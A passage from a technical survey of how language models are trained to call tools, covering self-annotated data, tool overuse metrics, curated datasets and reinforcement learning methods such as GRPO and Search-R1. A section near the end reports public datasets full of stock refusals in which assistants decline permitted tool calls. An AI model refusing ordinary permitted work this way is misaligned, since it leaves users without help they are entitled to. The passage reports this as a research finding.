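| Prompted without tools | 77.9 | 66.9 | 40.3 | 31.6 |
| Prompted with tools | 75.8 (14.5) | 64.2 (7.2) | 38.9 (16.5) | 34.2 (36.2) |
| Trained on attempts with calls | 65.9 (67.0) | 48.6 (75.2) | 37.7 (62.1) | 35.0 (84.8) |
| Trained on the mixture | 75.9 (6.6) | 64.6 (5.1) | 40.3 (6.4) | 35.7 (34.7) |
| Trained on attempts without calls | 77.6 (1.5) | 64.6 (0.5) | 39.5 (1.8) | 33.6 (9.6) |

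Training only on attempts with tool calls raised the call rate on GSM8K from 7.2% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.6%. On TriviaQA, the call rate rose from 14.5% to 67.0% and accuracy fell by almost ten points. The filter had kept only attempts that ended in a correct answer, but that didn't guarantee that calling a tool would be a good policy on other questions. The training data also never showed the model answering without a call.

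Part of the loss on GSM8K came from calls that failed. Only 68.1% of the calls ran without an error, so the model received about 24 error messages per 100 problems, compared with about two when it rarely called the calculator.

Tool calls that run can also make an answer worse. Luo and colleagues show two cases from the prompted model, before any fine-tuning. When asked which US state Nicole Kidman was born in, the model correctly answered Hawaii without tools. With tools, it searched for her name, received a passage about one of her films and gave no answer. In the other case, the model had to find the volume of Timothy's locker, given that Peter's locker measures 5 cubic inches and is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. Without tools, it correctly answered 40 cubic inches. With tools, it wrote that it should multiply 5 by 4 but sent 1/4 × 5 to the calculator,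 then doubled the result, 1.25, and answered 2.5.

With the mixture, the rate of tool calls on GSM8K fell to 5.1% and accuracy returned to 64.6%. This was no better than training on attempts without calls, so calling tools didn't measurably improve accuracy there. Both versions still scored below the 66.9% that the untrained model reached when the prompt didn't mention tools.

Tools clearly helped only on rare facts. On PopQA, the mixture scored 35.7%, compared with 31.6% for the model prompted without tools. On a separate test set, the scores were 35.3% and 31.6%, the 3.7-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. The version trained on attempts with calls made 84.8 calls per 100 PopQA answers and scored 35.0%, so its 50 additional calls per 100 answers did not improve accuracy. The search engine was one limit, since only about 38% of its replies on PopQA contained the correct answer.

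The mixture-trained model called tools about seven times as often on PopQA as on GSM8K, but the prompted model already called them five times as often, so most of this selectivity was there before self-training. The mixture-trained model scored 2.1 points higher on PopQA than the model trained on the call-free set, which is a small difference for a test of 1,000 questions, where the sampling error on each score is about 1.5 points.

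Luo and colleagues also tried preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another. Each pair set a correct attempt with tools against a wrong attempt at the same question without them, so the data never included a question on which answering without a call was the better choice. This training hardly changed the model. The rate on GSM8K stayed between 7.8% and 10.6% in all variants, and accuracy on TriviaQA was slightly lower than with prompting alone.

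### The share of call-free examples

The main lesson I take from these experiments is that a model's general readiness to call a tool depends on how often its training data shows it not calling when it could have. In the data of Luo and colleagues, each answer involves one decision about whether to call. The set of attempts with calls therefore contains no examples of not calling, and the model trained on it calls most of the time. Toolformer's training texts also each contain a call, but the model could call at every token position, and at nearly all of them it doesn't. The resulting model rarely calls unless the decoding rule makes calls more likely.

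The paper does not report how many attempts each set contained, but the prompted model's results allow a rough estimate. If that model behaved on the training questions as it did on the validation questions, the mixture had around 12,400 correct attempts, and at most 2,000 of them, or 16%, contained a call. The model trained on this data rarely called tools, as would be expected from so few examples with calls.

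The sets also differed in size and in the questions they covered, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the share of calls. A more convincing experiment would keep both constant and change only that share. *PRIOR* (2026) reports a related experiment on models that handle both images and text, which varies the number of calls in the supervised examples and keeps the later RL training the same.

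Two studies found similar results with training data that the model had not annotated itself. *GPT4Tools* (2023) taught models to call image tools and found that training only on examples with calls biased them towards calling and made them worse at recognising when a tool was appropriate. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on data in which almost every reply was a call. On 48 prompts that tested whether it could refrain from calling, the model answered without a call 17 times before fine-tuning and never afterwards. The fine-tuned model also called a tool on 70 of the test's 72 prompts that needed no tool. The experiment was a single training run with a small test, but the effect is too large to be sampling error.

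### Unnecessary calls in other supervised models

Researchers now use the term tool overuse for calls that a model didn't need to make. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) define the overuse rate as α · β, where α is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool when it has the chance. The product is the share of all questions that receive an unnecessary call.

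Toolformer reports enough figures to calculate its overuse rate under this definition. On T-REx, the same trained model had an overuse rate of about 8.5% with greedy decoding and 34.5% with the top-ten rule.

To reduce overuse, Qian and colleagues built training examples that mix steps a model can do alone with steps that need a tool. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, including a sentence at each step on why a tool was or was not necessary, and people checked 5% of the data. The team then fine-tuned several models on it. The overuse rates compare these with the original models, which had only a prompt describing the tools:

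| Test | Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 37.8% |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 30.3% | 15.8% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| MATH | Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 7.8% |

Fine-tuning roughly halved overuse on GSM8K, which was not among the training tasks, and Llama's accuracy stayed at 83%. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Llama's overuse rate barely changed, even though its calls per problem fell from 1.93 to 0.88. The rate counts a question once no matter how many calls the model makes, so cutting several calls to one doesn't lower it.

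Mistral's lower rates don't necessarily show better judgement. It answered only 50.6% of the GSM8K questions without tools, compared with 82.3% for Llama, and a tool call counts as overuse only when the model could have answered without it. Dividing each model's prompted rate by its accuracy without tools gives β, about 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral.

The SMART data also fits the lesson about call-free examples. In the mathematics part, 13% of the steps used a tool, and the models made fewer calls on math problems after fine-tuning. In the part on vague user requests, where the tool is a question to the user, 45% of the steps used it, and four of the five models asked more questions after fine-tuning. But the tasks differ in how much they need a tool, so the share of steps that use one may not fully explain these changes. GPT-4o wrote the examples, so the results only resemble what self-annotated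 data would produce.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary tool use in six openly available models that others had trained. They called a GSM8K problem simple if a model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. The models averaged 0.86 calls on simple problems and 0.93 on the rest, so difficulty hardly affected how often they called. Access to a tool lowered their average accuracy on the simple problems from 95.8% to 81.3%. Two small Llama models account for most of that drop, while the four Qwen models lost between 1.5 and 5.3 points.

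The drop is probably somewhat overstated. A problem counts as simple partly because the attempts without tools happened to go well, so a fresh set of attempts would score a little lower even without a tool. This doesn't affect the call counts, and other work supports them. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that several models called a calculator on nearly every item of a synthetic arithmetic test, even where they didn't need it and the call made the result worse. These measurements describe current models in general and can't be traced to any one kind of training data.

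One experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes closer to self-training. They paired attempts at the same GSM8K training problem, one with few calls and one with many, and trained Qwen3-8B to favour the one with few. Its calls per GSM8K test question fell from 2.2 to 1.6, and its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.6%. Luo's team, in contrast, always favoured the attempt with a tool in their preference pairs. This difference suggests that preference training can reduce calling if the data includes cases where fewer calls are better. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) also found preference training considerably better than ordinary fine-tuning at teaching models when to call a tool, when to ask the user for more information and when to admit that no available tool can help.

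### Measuring a calling habit

You can find most of these patterns by running the same test twice, once with calls allowed and once with calls disabled. The prompt should be identical in both runs. Luo and colleagues changed the prompt when they removed the tools, so some of the difference between their first two rows may come from the wording. Toolformer's comparison avoids this problem because it only blocks the call token.

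The call rate is the easiest figure to obtain. It shows whether a model calls tools constantly, as the model trained only on attempts with calls did, or neglects a tool, as happened with translation from Hindi. It doesn't measure the quality of the calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which uses the same measure, points out that a call counts even if the tool returns a wrong result.

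Accuracy with and without calls shows whether the habit helps. Let c be the call rate, a the accuracy on the examples with a call, and u the accuracy on those same examples with calls disabled. The calls then change overall accuracy by

c · (a − u).

For Toolformer on T-REx under greedy decoding, this is 0.403 × (53.0 − 21.0) = 12.9 points. The product c · u is the overuse rate, so the same two runs also measure how many calls were unnecessary. If the overall difference is near zero, the calls may have had no effect, or they may have corrected as many answers as they spoiled. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish the two. *To Call or Not to Call* makes this argument for judging each question separately. It found that some models recognised when they needed help but used the tool badly, while others made unnecessary calls on some questions and missed useful ones on others.

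If a model has low accuracy on the examples where it makes no call, it is probably calling too little. It may still be choosing sensibly which examples to leave alone, which is the case if its accuracy on them is higher than its average over all examples without calls. Under greedy decoding, Toolformer made no call and answered wrongly on 73% of all Web Questions examples. A search would not have fixed all of these answers, so 73% is an upper limit on the share of examples where it missed a useful call.

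A test should therefore include questions that a model can answer without tools and questions that it can't. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) sorts its 2,700 test tasks into three levels of difficulty and checks the levels by making models answer without tools. Calls on the easy tasks indicate overuse, and missing calls on the hard ones indicate that the model fails to detect when it needs a tool. Each question should also appear in several wordings, because Toolformer was so sensitive to phrasing.

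## Why curated trajectories replaced self-annotated text

Toolformer learned to use five tools. To add a sixth, Schick and colleagues would have had to write another prompt, annotate more text and fine-tune the model again. Developers of chat assistants soon wanted models that could use an unfamiliar tool from a description in the prompt, combine several tools for one request, and recover from failed calls. Some of these tools would also change things, for instance by cancelling an order. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the datasets that followed Toolformer as synthesized rather than self-annotated. In most of them, a strong model writes requests and solutions, and automatic checks discard the bad ones.

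### What web text could not supply

*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Palo Alto. The model has to choose a weather function and fill in two arguments, the place and the day. Four of Toolformer's tools took a single piece of free text, and the calendar took no input. A web service may require several named arguments, each with its own type and permitted values, and a model gets no practice at filling them in from ordinary prose.

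Many requests also take several steps, but Toolformer's texts contain no user, and its calls never build on each other. Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) write in *ToolAlpaca* that no varied training set existed because there was no ready collection of usable APIs, and because real tool use goes back and forth between user, model and tool, which makes examples laborious to write by hand.

Tools that change something are a harder problem. Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools by their effect. A pure tool only computes, a read tool looks something up, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool does something irreversible. They count sending an email as destructive because the recipients will have read it. All five of Toolformer's tools are pure or read tools, so it could safely run every draft call.

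A simulated mailbox would make it safe to send draft emails too, but the loss filter would still fail. An email tool returns a confirmation, which is almost no help in predicting the next five tokens of a web page. The call is valuable because of the change it makes, which the loss filter doesn't measure. Web pages also rarely include situations that need such a call, like a person asking an assistant to cancel a meeting and then confirming which one.

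The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) dates the shift to supervised training to 2023 and 2024. In its account, developers wanted to move away from prompting, which was slow and expensive and often failed over long sequences of steps. It puts Toolformer in the same stage as ToolAlpaca because both fine-tune a model on examples of tool use. That grouping is reasonable, since later work kept the fine-tuning step and changed who wrote the examples and how developers tested them.

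### Stronger models write the examples

Tang and colleagues began with an online list of more than 1,400 web services and picked 500 at random. They took only the name and short introduction of each, so it didn't matter whether the service still worked. The rest of the procedure used OpenAI models:

1. ChatGPT expanded each introduction into full documentation, with functions, inputs and outputs.
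2. Playing the user, ChatGPT wrote ten requests for each tool. One asked for a list of holidays in Japan in the following year.
3. Playing the assistant, GPT-3.5 reasoned about the request and wrote a call to a function named getHolidays, with Japan as the country and 2024 as the year.
4. Playing the tool, ChatGPT invented a plausible reply from the documentation.
5. The assistant then called another function, asked the user for a missing detail, or gave its final answer.

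This produced 3,938 examples for more than 400 tools. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, an openly available chat model, on them and tested it on tools absent from the training data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as GPT-3.5. When they kept the number of examples constant, training on a wider range of tools gave better results, so variety seems to matter for using unfamiliar tools. Because the tools' replies are simulated, a call to a destructive tool does no harm. But a real service can return errors and badly formatted data that a simulated service may never produce.

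In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) used real services instead. They collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept the 16,464 that passed their quality checks. They gave ChatGPT the documentation for a few APIs at a time, along with three sample requests written by human experts, and had it write requests that those APIs could meet. For requests that needed several tools, they sampled two to five from the same category or collection, because randomly combined tools were rarely useful together.

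ChatGPT then tried to solve each request with real API calls. It received each reply before choosing the next step, so a later call could use an earlier result. A single attempt often got stuck, for instance by repeating a faulty call, so the team added a function for giving up. When ChatGPT called it, the program went back to an earlier point and prompted ChatGPT for a different step. This repeated until one path led to an answer.

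ChatGPT solved 126,486 of the roughly 197,000 requests, or 64%, and the dataset contains 469,585 real calls. LLaMA fine-tuned on these solutions performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. ChatGPT both generated the training solutions and judged the comparison, although its decisions on whether a model had completed a request matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time.

### Format, execution and meaning

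APIGen puts more weight on testing the examples. A language model writes a request and the calls that should answer it, and the example must pass three checks. The format check rejects calls that a program can't parse, or that use a function or argument missing from the documentation. The execution check runs the calls and rejects those that return errors or time out. The semantic check gives the request, the calls and their results to another language model, which judges whether the results meet the request.

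Liu, Hoang and colleagues generated 40,000 examples with each of several models. The table shows how many examples from three of them failed at each check:

| Generating model | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |

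The loss filter would also reject most calls that fail the first two checks, because an error message seldom helps predict a sentence. But it needs extra model passes and a text to compare against, while a format check needs neither and rejects a malformed call before anything runs.

The semantic check has no counterpart in Toolformer. Suppose a user asks for the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris, and the model looks up only Palo Alto. The call is well formed and runs, and Toolformer's loss filter would keep it if the next few words gave the weather in Palo Alto. The semantic check rejects the example because half of the request is unanswered. For DeepSeek-Coder, this check removed 32% of the examples whose calls had run successfully, so successful execution alone is a weak guarantee that an example is good. But the check relies on another model to judge the example, whereas the loss filter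 compares the result with text that already exists.

An unnecessary call can pass all three of APIGen's checks. For example, a request for the square of 5 may produce a valid calculator call that runs and returns 25, although any capable model can answer correctly without a calculator. The loss filter would reject this call because the model already predicts "25" well without it. APIGen's checks don't make this comparison, so they don't test whether the model being trained needs the tool.

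Liu, Hoang and colleagues tested whether APIGen's filtering helps by putting rejected examples back into the training data. This lowered performance, more for their 1.3-billion-parameter model than for the larger one. APIGen's data covers only single exchanges with the user and excludes functions that take no arguments.

*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of tools to 26,507 APIs, many of them invented by a language model working from technical manuals and similar documents. Invented APIs can't run, so ToolACE replaced execution with rules. A program checks that the function exists, that the call includes every required argument, and that each value has the right form. Language models then examine separate aspects of the example, because asking them a single question about whether it was correct gave poor results.

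One of ToolACE's checking models looks for argument values that appear in neither the user's request nor the instructions. This addresses a weakness in Toolformer, where the annotating model could copy a detail from later text into a query, and the loss filter would keep the query if its result helped prediction. ToolACE's check would reject that query because the detail was not in the request or the instructions.

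ToolACE also uses loss, but to measure difficulty. For a request x and a response y with tokens t₁, …, tₙ, the model that will train on the data gives the average loss

H(x, y) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

The program prompts for a harder request when the loss is as low as on examples the model already gets right, and for an easier one when the loss is as high as on examples the model still fails to learn after fine-tuning. Like Toolformer, this adapts the data to a particular model. But H measures how hard the response is to write, not whether a tool's result improved anything.

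The 2026 pipeline *Firefly* works backward from results to requests. A strong model first explores real services, and the pipeline then has requests written to fit what the model found, so each task starts with a known outcome. This is closer to Toolformer, which starts with a known continuation and looks for a call that helps produce it. *Firefly* also stores the services' replies, because live services change and a correct example can become wrong. It produced 5,144 verified tasks for 993 tools.

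### What Meta did for Llama 3

Schick and colleagues developed Toolformer largely at Meta, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models to use tools differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contrasts its method with Toolformer's and describes tool training based on human annotations and preferences. The main tools were a search engine, a Python interpreter and the mathematical engine Wolfram Alpha.

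Human annotators worked through conversations one message at a time, choosing the better of two messages from the model or, if both had serious problems, editing one. That message became part of the conversation, and the model wrote the next pair. This gave feedback on each call and the model's reasoning about its result, whereas an answer filter accepts or rejects the whole attempt. Annotators started with single requests, then moved on to conversations, tasks with several steps and cases where a tool returned an unsatisfactory answer.

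Before human annotation began, however, Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 write requests that needed a tool, along with the calls. A program ran these calls, and the model wrote an answer from each result. The team removed about 30% of the single-call examples because the calls would not run or had formatting problems. Fine-tuning on the rest gave the model basic skills, so annotators had less to correct. This is still a form of bootstrapping, but with chat requests in place of web text and an execution check in place of the loss filter.

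Meta also tried to prevent unnecessary calls by adding easy maths and factual questions whose answers used no tools, even though the prompt made tools available. These examples teach the model to answer without calling an available tool. The call-only dataset that made Luo's model call so often had no such examples.

For unfamiliar tools, Meta extracted real functions from a large collection of public code and had Llama 3 write a request for each one. Several copies of Llama 3 also simulated longer conversations, much as in ToolAlpaca. In its other training, Meta usually generated several responses and kept the best. It skipped this step for tool use because it saw no gain on its tool benchmarks.

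Other developers have published large sets of trajectories. Kovalenko and Redchych cite NVIDIA's 2025 Nemotron-Agentic corpus and an earlier one from Nous Research, which provide hundreds of thousands of examples, including the tools' replies.

### How much each reason explains

Low yield was a drawback of Toolformer's method. Fewer than four in a thousand documents gave a useful calculation, while ChatGPT solved 64% of ToolLLM's requests. These numbers measure different things, since ToolLLM's requests were made to fit the tools. Web text is also plentiful, so Toolformer could have made up for the low yield by using more computing to process more of it.

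The stronger reason was coverage. Web pages rarely show an assistant asking which order to cancel, receiving an answer and then canceling it, and more computation would not change that. This gap began to matter when models moved from text completion to chat. Toolformer could start a call before any token, whereas a chat model mainly has to decide, after each message, whether to call a tool, ask a question or answer.

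Strong teacher models made it possible to replace self-annotated text with curated trajectories. APIGen's table shows how much the quality of the model generating the data matters, and GPT-J would presumably have done much worse than DeepSeek-Coder. But strong teachers don't by themselves explain why developers abandoned annotated text, because a strong teacher could annotate text too.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this with chat data in *ToolBridge*. Llama3-70B selected 15% of 10 million entries from existing datasets as suitable for a tool. GPT-4o-mini inserted Python code into the replies, and a program ran it. The team dropped an entry if the code's result did not appear in the text that followed. This process left 178,023 entries, or 1.8% of the original total. Most of the discarded entries had no good place for a call, and many others had formatting errors or code that would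 not run.

ToolBridge's last test is similar to the loss filter but cruder. It would drop the calculator call in the sentence about 1,400 participants, because "0.29" does not appear in "29%". It also kept a call that computes the square of 5. Still, before Jin and colleagues applied the test, models trained on the data sometimes ignored the results of their own code, and the test fixed this. That is some evidence against the argument that irrelevant results teach useful caution, although the two datasets differ in many ways.

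### The missing comparison

A fair comparison of self-annotated and teacher-written calls would use the same model, tools and number of examples. One dataset would contain calls that the model wrote and selected by loss, and the other would contain calls that a teacher wrote and a pipeline such as APIGen's checked. Jin and colleagues tested whether the calls help, rather than whether a teacher should write them, by training Llama3-8B on ToolBridge with the calls and again with the calls removed. On one set of computation questions, such as finding the smallest prime above a given number, accuracy was 69.2% with calls and 22.4% without. On GSM8K, it was 55.8% with calls and 53.4% without.

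The LLaMA-2 experiment by Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues did keep the model the same, but the worked solutions that beat Toolformer's method contained no tool calls. The experiment therefore doesn't show that curated tool calls are better than self-annotated ones.

High benchmark scores don't show that curated trajectories teach tool use better than self-annotated text. APIGen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.65% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of whether models write correct calls, and ranked above GPT-4o in June 2024. The model it started from scored 40.41%, which is strong evidence that training on APIGen's data improves function calling. But Toolformer's data had no structured requests of the kind BFCL tests, so a model trained on it would start at a disadvantage. These projects' case for curated trajectories therefore rests on the tasks the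 trajectories cover and how easily developers can produce them.

### What curation costs

A student model also learns its teacher's unwanted behavior. Kovalenko and Redchych found that widely used public datasets contain many stock refusals, in which the assistant declines to call a tool. Training a small model on these datasets cut its accuracy on the synthetic part of BFCL from 88.0% to 31.4%. Removing the refusals brought it back up to 84.8%. The team had seen no problem on its own test tasks, so a developer who tested only on similar data would have missed the damage.

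Filtering out too many refusals made the model stop refusing when no tool was suitable. A dataset therefore needs examples of both tool calls and refusals, with clear cues for when each is appropriate.

Coverage also remains narrower than the number of APIs suggests. The public datasets that Kovalenko and Redchych examined record whether a call is valid but not what it changes, so a checker can't use them to tell whether the user approved a deletion or whether an assistant placed the same order twice. The researchers therefore built a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect. Fine-tuning on tasks from this office raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 53% to 99% on similar tasks, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used. The model also called the new tools efficiently, but it only partly kept its habit of asking before a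 destructive action.

### The case for self-generated data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolACE-DEV*, object to relying on a stronger teacher model because it is expensive to run, private user requests can't be sent to an outside company, and its examples may assume knowledge that the student model lacks. When the student lacks that knowledge, they argue, it memorises the examples instead of learning a general skill, and may start inventing facts.

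In this alternative, Llama-3.1-8B writes its own data. For each new request, the model invents definitions of suitable tools and writes several candidate solutions that use them. A program removes badly formed solutions and keeps the one that appears most often. The model then trains on the solutions that were kept, for up to three rounds of 10,000 requests each. It scored 82.44% on the single-exchange part of BFCL, compared with 80.70% for the original ToolACE model.

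This result gives only modest support for self-generated data. The model had already trained on 20,000 examples from GPT-4, so it still relied on another model. Huang and colleagues also reported the best of the three rounds, which slightly favours their method if they chose that round by its benchmark score.

The majority vote is a weaker test than Toolformer's. The invented tools never run, and the request has no known answer, so nothing outside the model shows whether the most common solution is correct. A mistake the model makes consistently will win the vote and enter the next round of training, the kind of entrenched error Yarowsky warned about.

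Self-generation works better as one part of a pipeline with outside checks. When an example passes APIGen's checks, APIGen adds it back to the pool it draws sample prompts from. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same, starting with a small set of handwritten trajectories. It also removes examples with near-identical calls, because a pool that grows from its own output can lose variety.

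## Why reinforcement learning replaced one-off filtering

A curated dataset stays the same while the model trained on it changes. Once the model learns its teacher's solutions, it makes mistakes of its own, and the dataset may not correct them. Filtering had a milder form of this problem. GPT-J wrote all of Toolformer's candidate calls before fine-tuning began, and TALM collected new attempts only once in each of its three rounds.

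Reinforcement learning (RL) alternates between sampling and training, often for hundreds of steps, so the attempts always come from a recent version of the model. Hu and colleagues date the start of this stage of tool training to 2024. They say fixed examples gave models too little practice at exploring, recovering from errors and adapting over long tasks.

Fresh samples matter most for calls that the model rarely makes. Suppose a question needs two particular searches, and the model writes each once in 100 attempts. If the two are independent, both appear in about one in 10,000 attempts, which is too rare to expect in TALM's 600 attempts per problem. But the first search may be enough to answer some easier questions. If RL on those questions leads the model to write that search in half of all attempts, the pair appears about once in 200. The model can therefore learn a sequence of calls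 that no prompt demonstrated, although RL still can't reward a call that the model never samples.

RL also uses failed attempts, which an answer filter discards, by lowering the probability of what the model wrote in them. Like an answer filter, the reward usually applies to the whole attempt, including searches that only prepare for the next search.

### Four attempts at one question

Much of this work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In RL, a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses what to do next. GRPO improves it by comparing several attempts at the same question:

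1. The model makes a group of attempts, calling tools as it goes.
2. A rule gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A program works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
4. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

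For attempt i with reward Rᵢ, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, give the advantage as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the question is what percentage of 1,400 participants passed a test if 400 did, to the nearest whole number. These four attempts are invented:

| Attempt | What the model does | Answer | Reward | Answer filter | Advantage |
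|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls 400 / 1400, gets 0.29 | 29% | 1 | Keeps it | +1 |
| 2 | Works it out without a tool | 29% | 1 | Keeps it | +1 |
| 3 | Calls 1400 / 400, gets 3.5 | 3.5% | 0 | Drops it | −1 |
| 4 | Calls 400 / 1400, gets 0.29 | 0.29% | 0 | Drops it | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. With an answer filter, the model would train only on attempts 1 and 2. GRPO also makes the upside-down division in attempt 3 less likely.

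Attempts 1 and 4 contain the same call but have opposite advantages, so their effects on that call roughly cancel. The remaining effect is on the step from 0.29 to 29%, where attempt 4 went wrong. Attempt 2 makes the model more likely to answer without the calculator. One small group can easily push a model in an unhelpful direction, and training depends on these chance effects averaging out over many questions.

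If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no signal. If only one is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a large effect, unlike in TALM.

The update has limits. For each token the model wrote, let r be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The token contributes

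min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

to the quantity that training maximises, where "clip" holds r between the two bounds. If ε is 0.2, a token in a successful attempt contributes nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. In a failed attempt, there is nothing more to gain once the probability has fallen by 20%. A further penalty grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference copy. These limits help to keep training on failures stable.

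Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older, related method, uses the same clipping as GRPO. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward from an unfinished attempt, and the advantage depends on how the attempt turned out compared with that prediction. GRPO uses a group average instead of the second model, which saves memory.

### Leaving tool results out of the loss

As in TALM, developers usually mask tool results, which leaves them out of the loss. If retrieved passages counted toward the loss, the model would learn to write the passages itself after a correct answer and to avoid their wording after a wrong one, neither of which would improve its searches.

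In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that masking the retrieved text improved accuracy when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to use a search engine. With masking, the model gave exactly the right answer to an average of 43.1% of questions across seven benchmarks, compared with 34.3% without it. Masking improved the score on all seven.

The decision to mask text during training depends on whether the model wrote it. In SIGHT, the model summarises each search result before it continues reasoning. Zhong and colleagues mask the result but train on the summary.

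### From TRICE to Search-R1

TRICE, introduced by Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023) in *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback*, was an early attempt to go beyond imitation. Before fine-tuning the model, they asked it each question. They left tool calls out of the training examples for questions it answered correctly, and had ChatGPT write calls for those it failed. The first stage of training was fine-tuning on these examples, so it already took account of what that model could do without tools.

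The second stage ranked five responses to each question. Two OpenAI models and two small open models wrote four of them, and the fifth was the example from the first stage, which always ranked highest. Among the other four, correct answers ranked above wrong ones, and ties went to the response that matched the example's choice of whether to use a tool. If the model being trained gave a lower-ranked response a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-ranked one, the difference was added to its loss.

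Qiao and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with execution feedback, but the term only loosely fits, because other models wrote most of the responses before the stage began and the model in training generated no new ones during it. Still, the model did learn from wrong answers, and the procedure finished within ten hours on one graphics processor.

The second stage also changed how often the model called tools. After imitation, the open chat model Vicuna relied on tools more heavily on most tasks. The second stage then reduced this reliance while accuracy rose. The exception was completing factual statements, where the model had learned to call tools too rarely and the second stage made it call them more often. With separate training for each task, Vicuna averaged 42.4% over eight benchmarks, compared with 38.7% after fine-tuning only on examples with tool calls. The second stage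 alone gave poor results.

In Search-R1, the model generates its attempts during training. It receives a question and a prompt describing how to write a search and an answer, with no example of a search session. It can search repeatedly, and each search returns three passages from Wikipedia. If it writes neither a valid search nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for the searches.

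The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B over the seven benchmarks:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| No search, no training | 18.1% |
| One retrieval before answering, no training | 30.4% |
| RL without search | 27.6% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

Search-R1 beat the baseline that retrieves once before answering by 12.7 points. That baseline is close to the control that TALM lacked, but it was untrained, so some of the gain may come from Search-R1 learning to give answers in the form that exact matching requires. The baseline that used RL without search was trained but had no retrieved passages. The results therefore show that learning to search with RL works well, but they don't isolate how much better the learned queries are.

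It also leaves open how RL compares with filtering. A baseline with ordinary supervised fine-tuning averaged 20.7%, but it did not fine-tune the model on its own successful searches.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues used PPO for these results and also tried GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward could collapse after many steps. Its final score for the 7-billion-parameter model in the table was 35.0%, far below PPO's. On the other three models they tested, GRPO finished about one point ahead, so the choice of algorithm seems to affect the risk of a failed run more than the average score.

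### ReTool and the gain over filtered imitation

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer comparison with filtering, because its first stage used data filtered by final answer. The researchers started with written solutions to maths problems, and an automatic procedure replaced hand calculations with Python code and its output. They then discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the rest.

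In the second stage, the model solved problems with a working Python interpreter and trained with PPO. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Code that ran without an error earned nothing extra, since the team wanted a simple reward that the model would find hard to exploit. The scores are for two years of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
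|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | – |
| Imitation, with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation and RL, without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation and RL, with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Adding RL to filtered imitation raised the score by 26.1 points on the 2024 problems and 14.8 points on the 2025 problems. ReTool reached its score in 400 training steps, while the model trained without code took 1,080 to reach its own. RL on text alone did not produce this gain, so the gain depended on practising with the interpreter.

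This is good evidence that a single round of filtered imitation leaves a lot unlearned, but weaker evidence that RL is better than filtering, because the imitation-only model received no further training. A fair test would have had that model attempt the same problems again and fine-tuned it on its correct solutions, using as much computation as RL did.

RL also changed how the model used code. By the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code. The programs were almost five times as long as before, and the model wrote them earlier in its responses. Responses became about 40% shorter because code replaced long written calculations. These figures come from competition problems on which code is often useful, so a high call rate is less worrying here than it was for simple sums.

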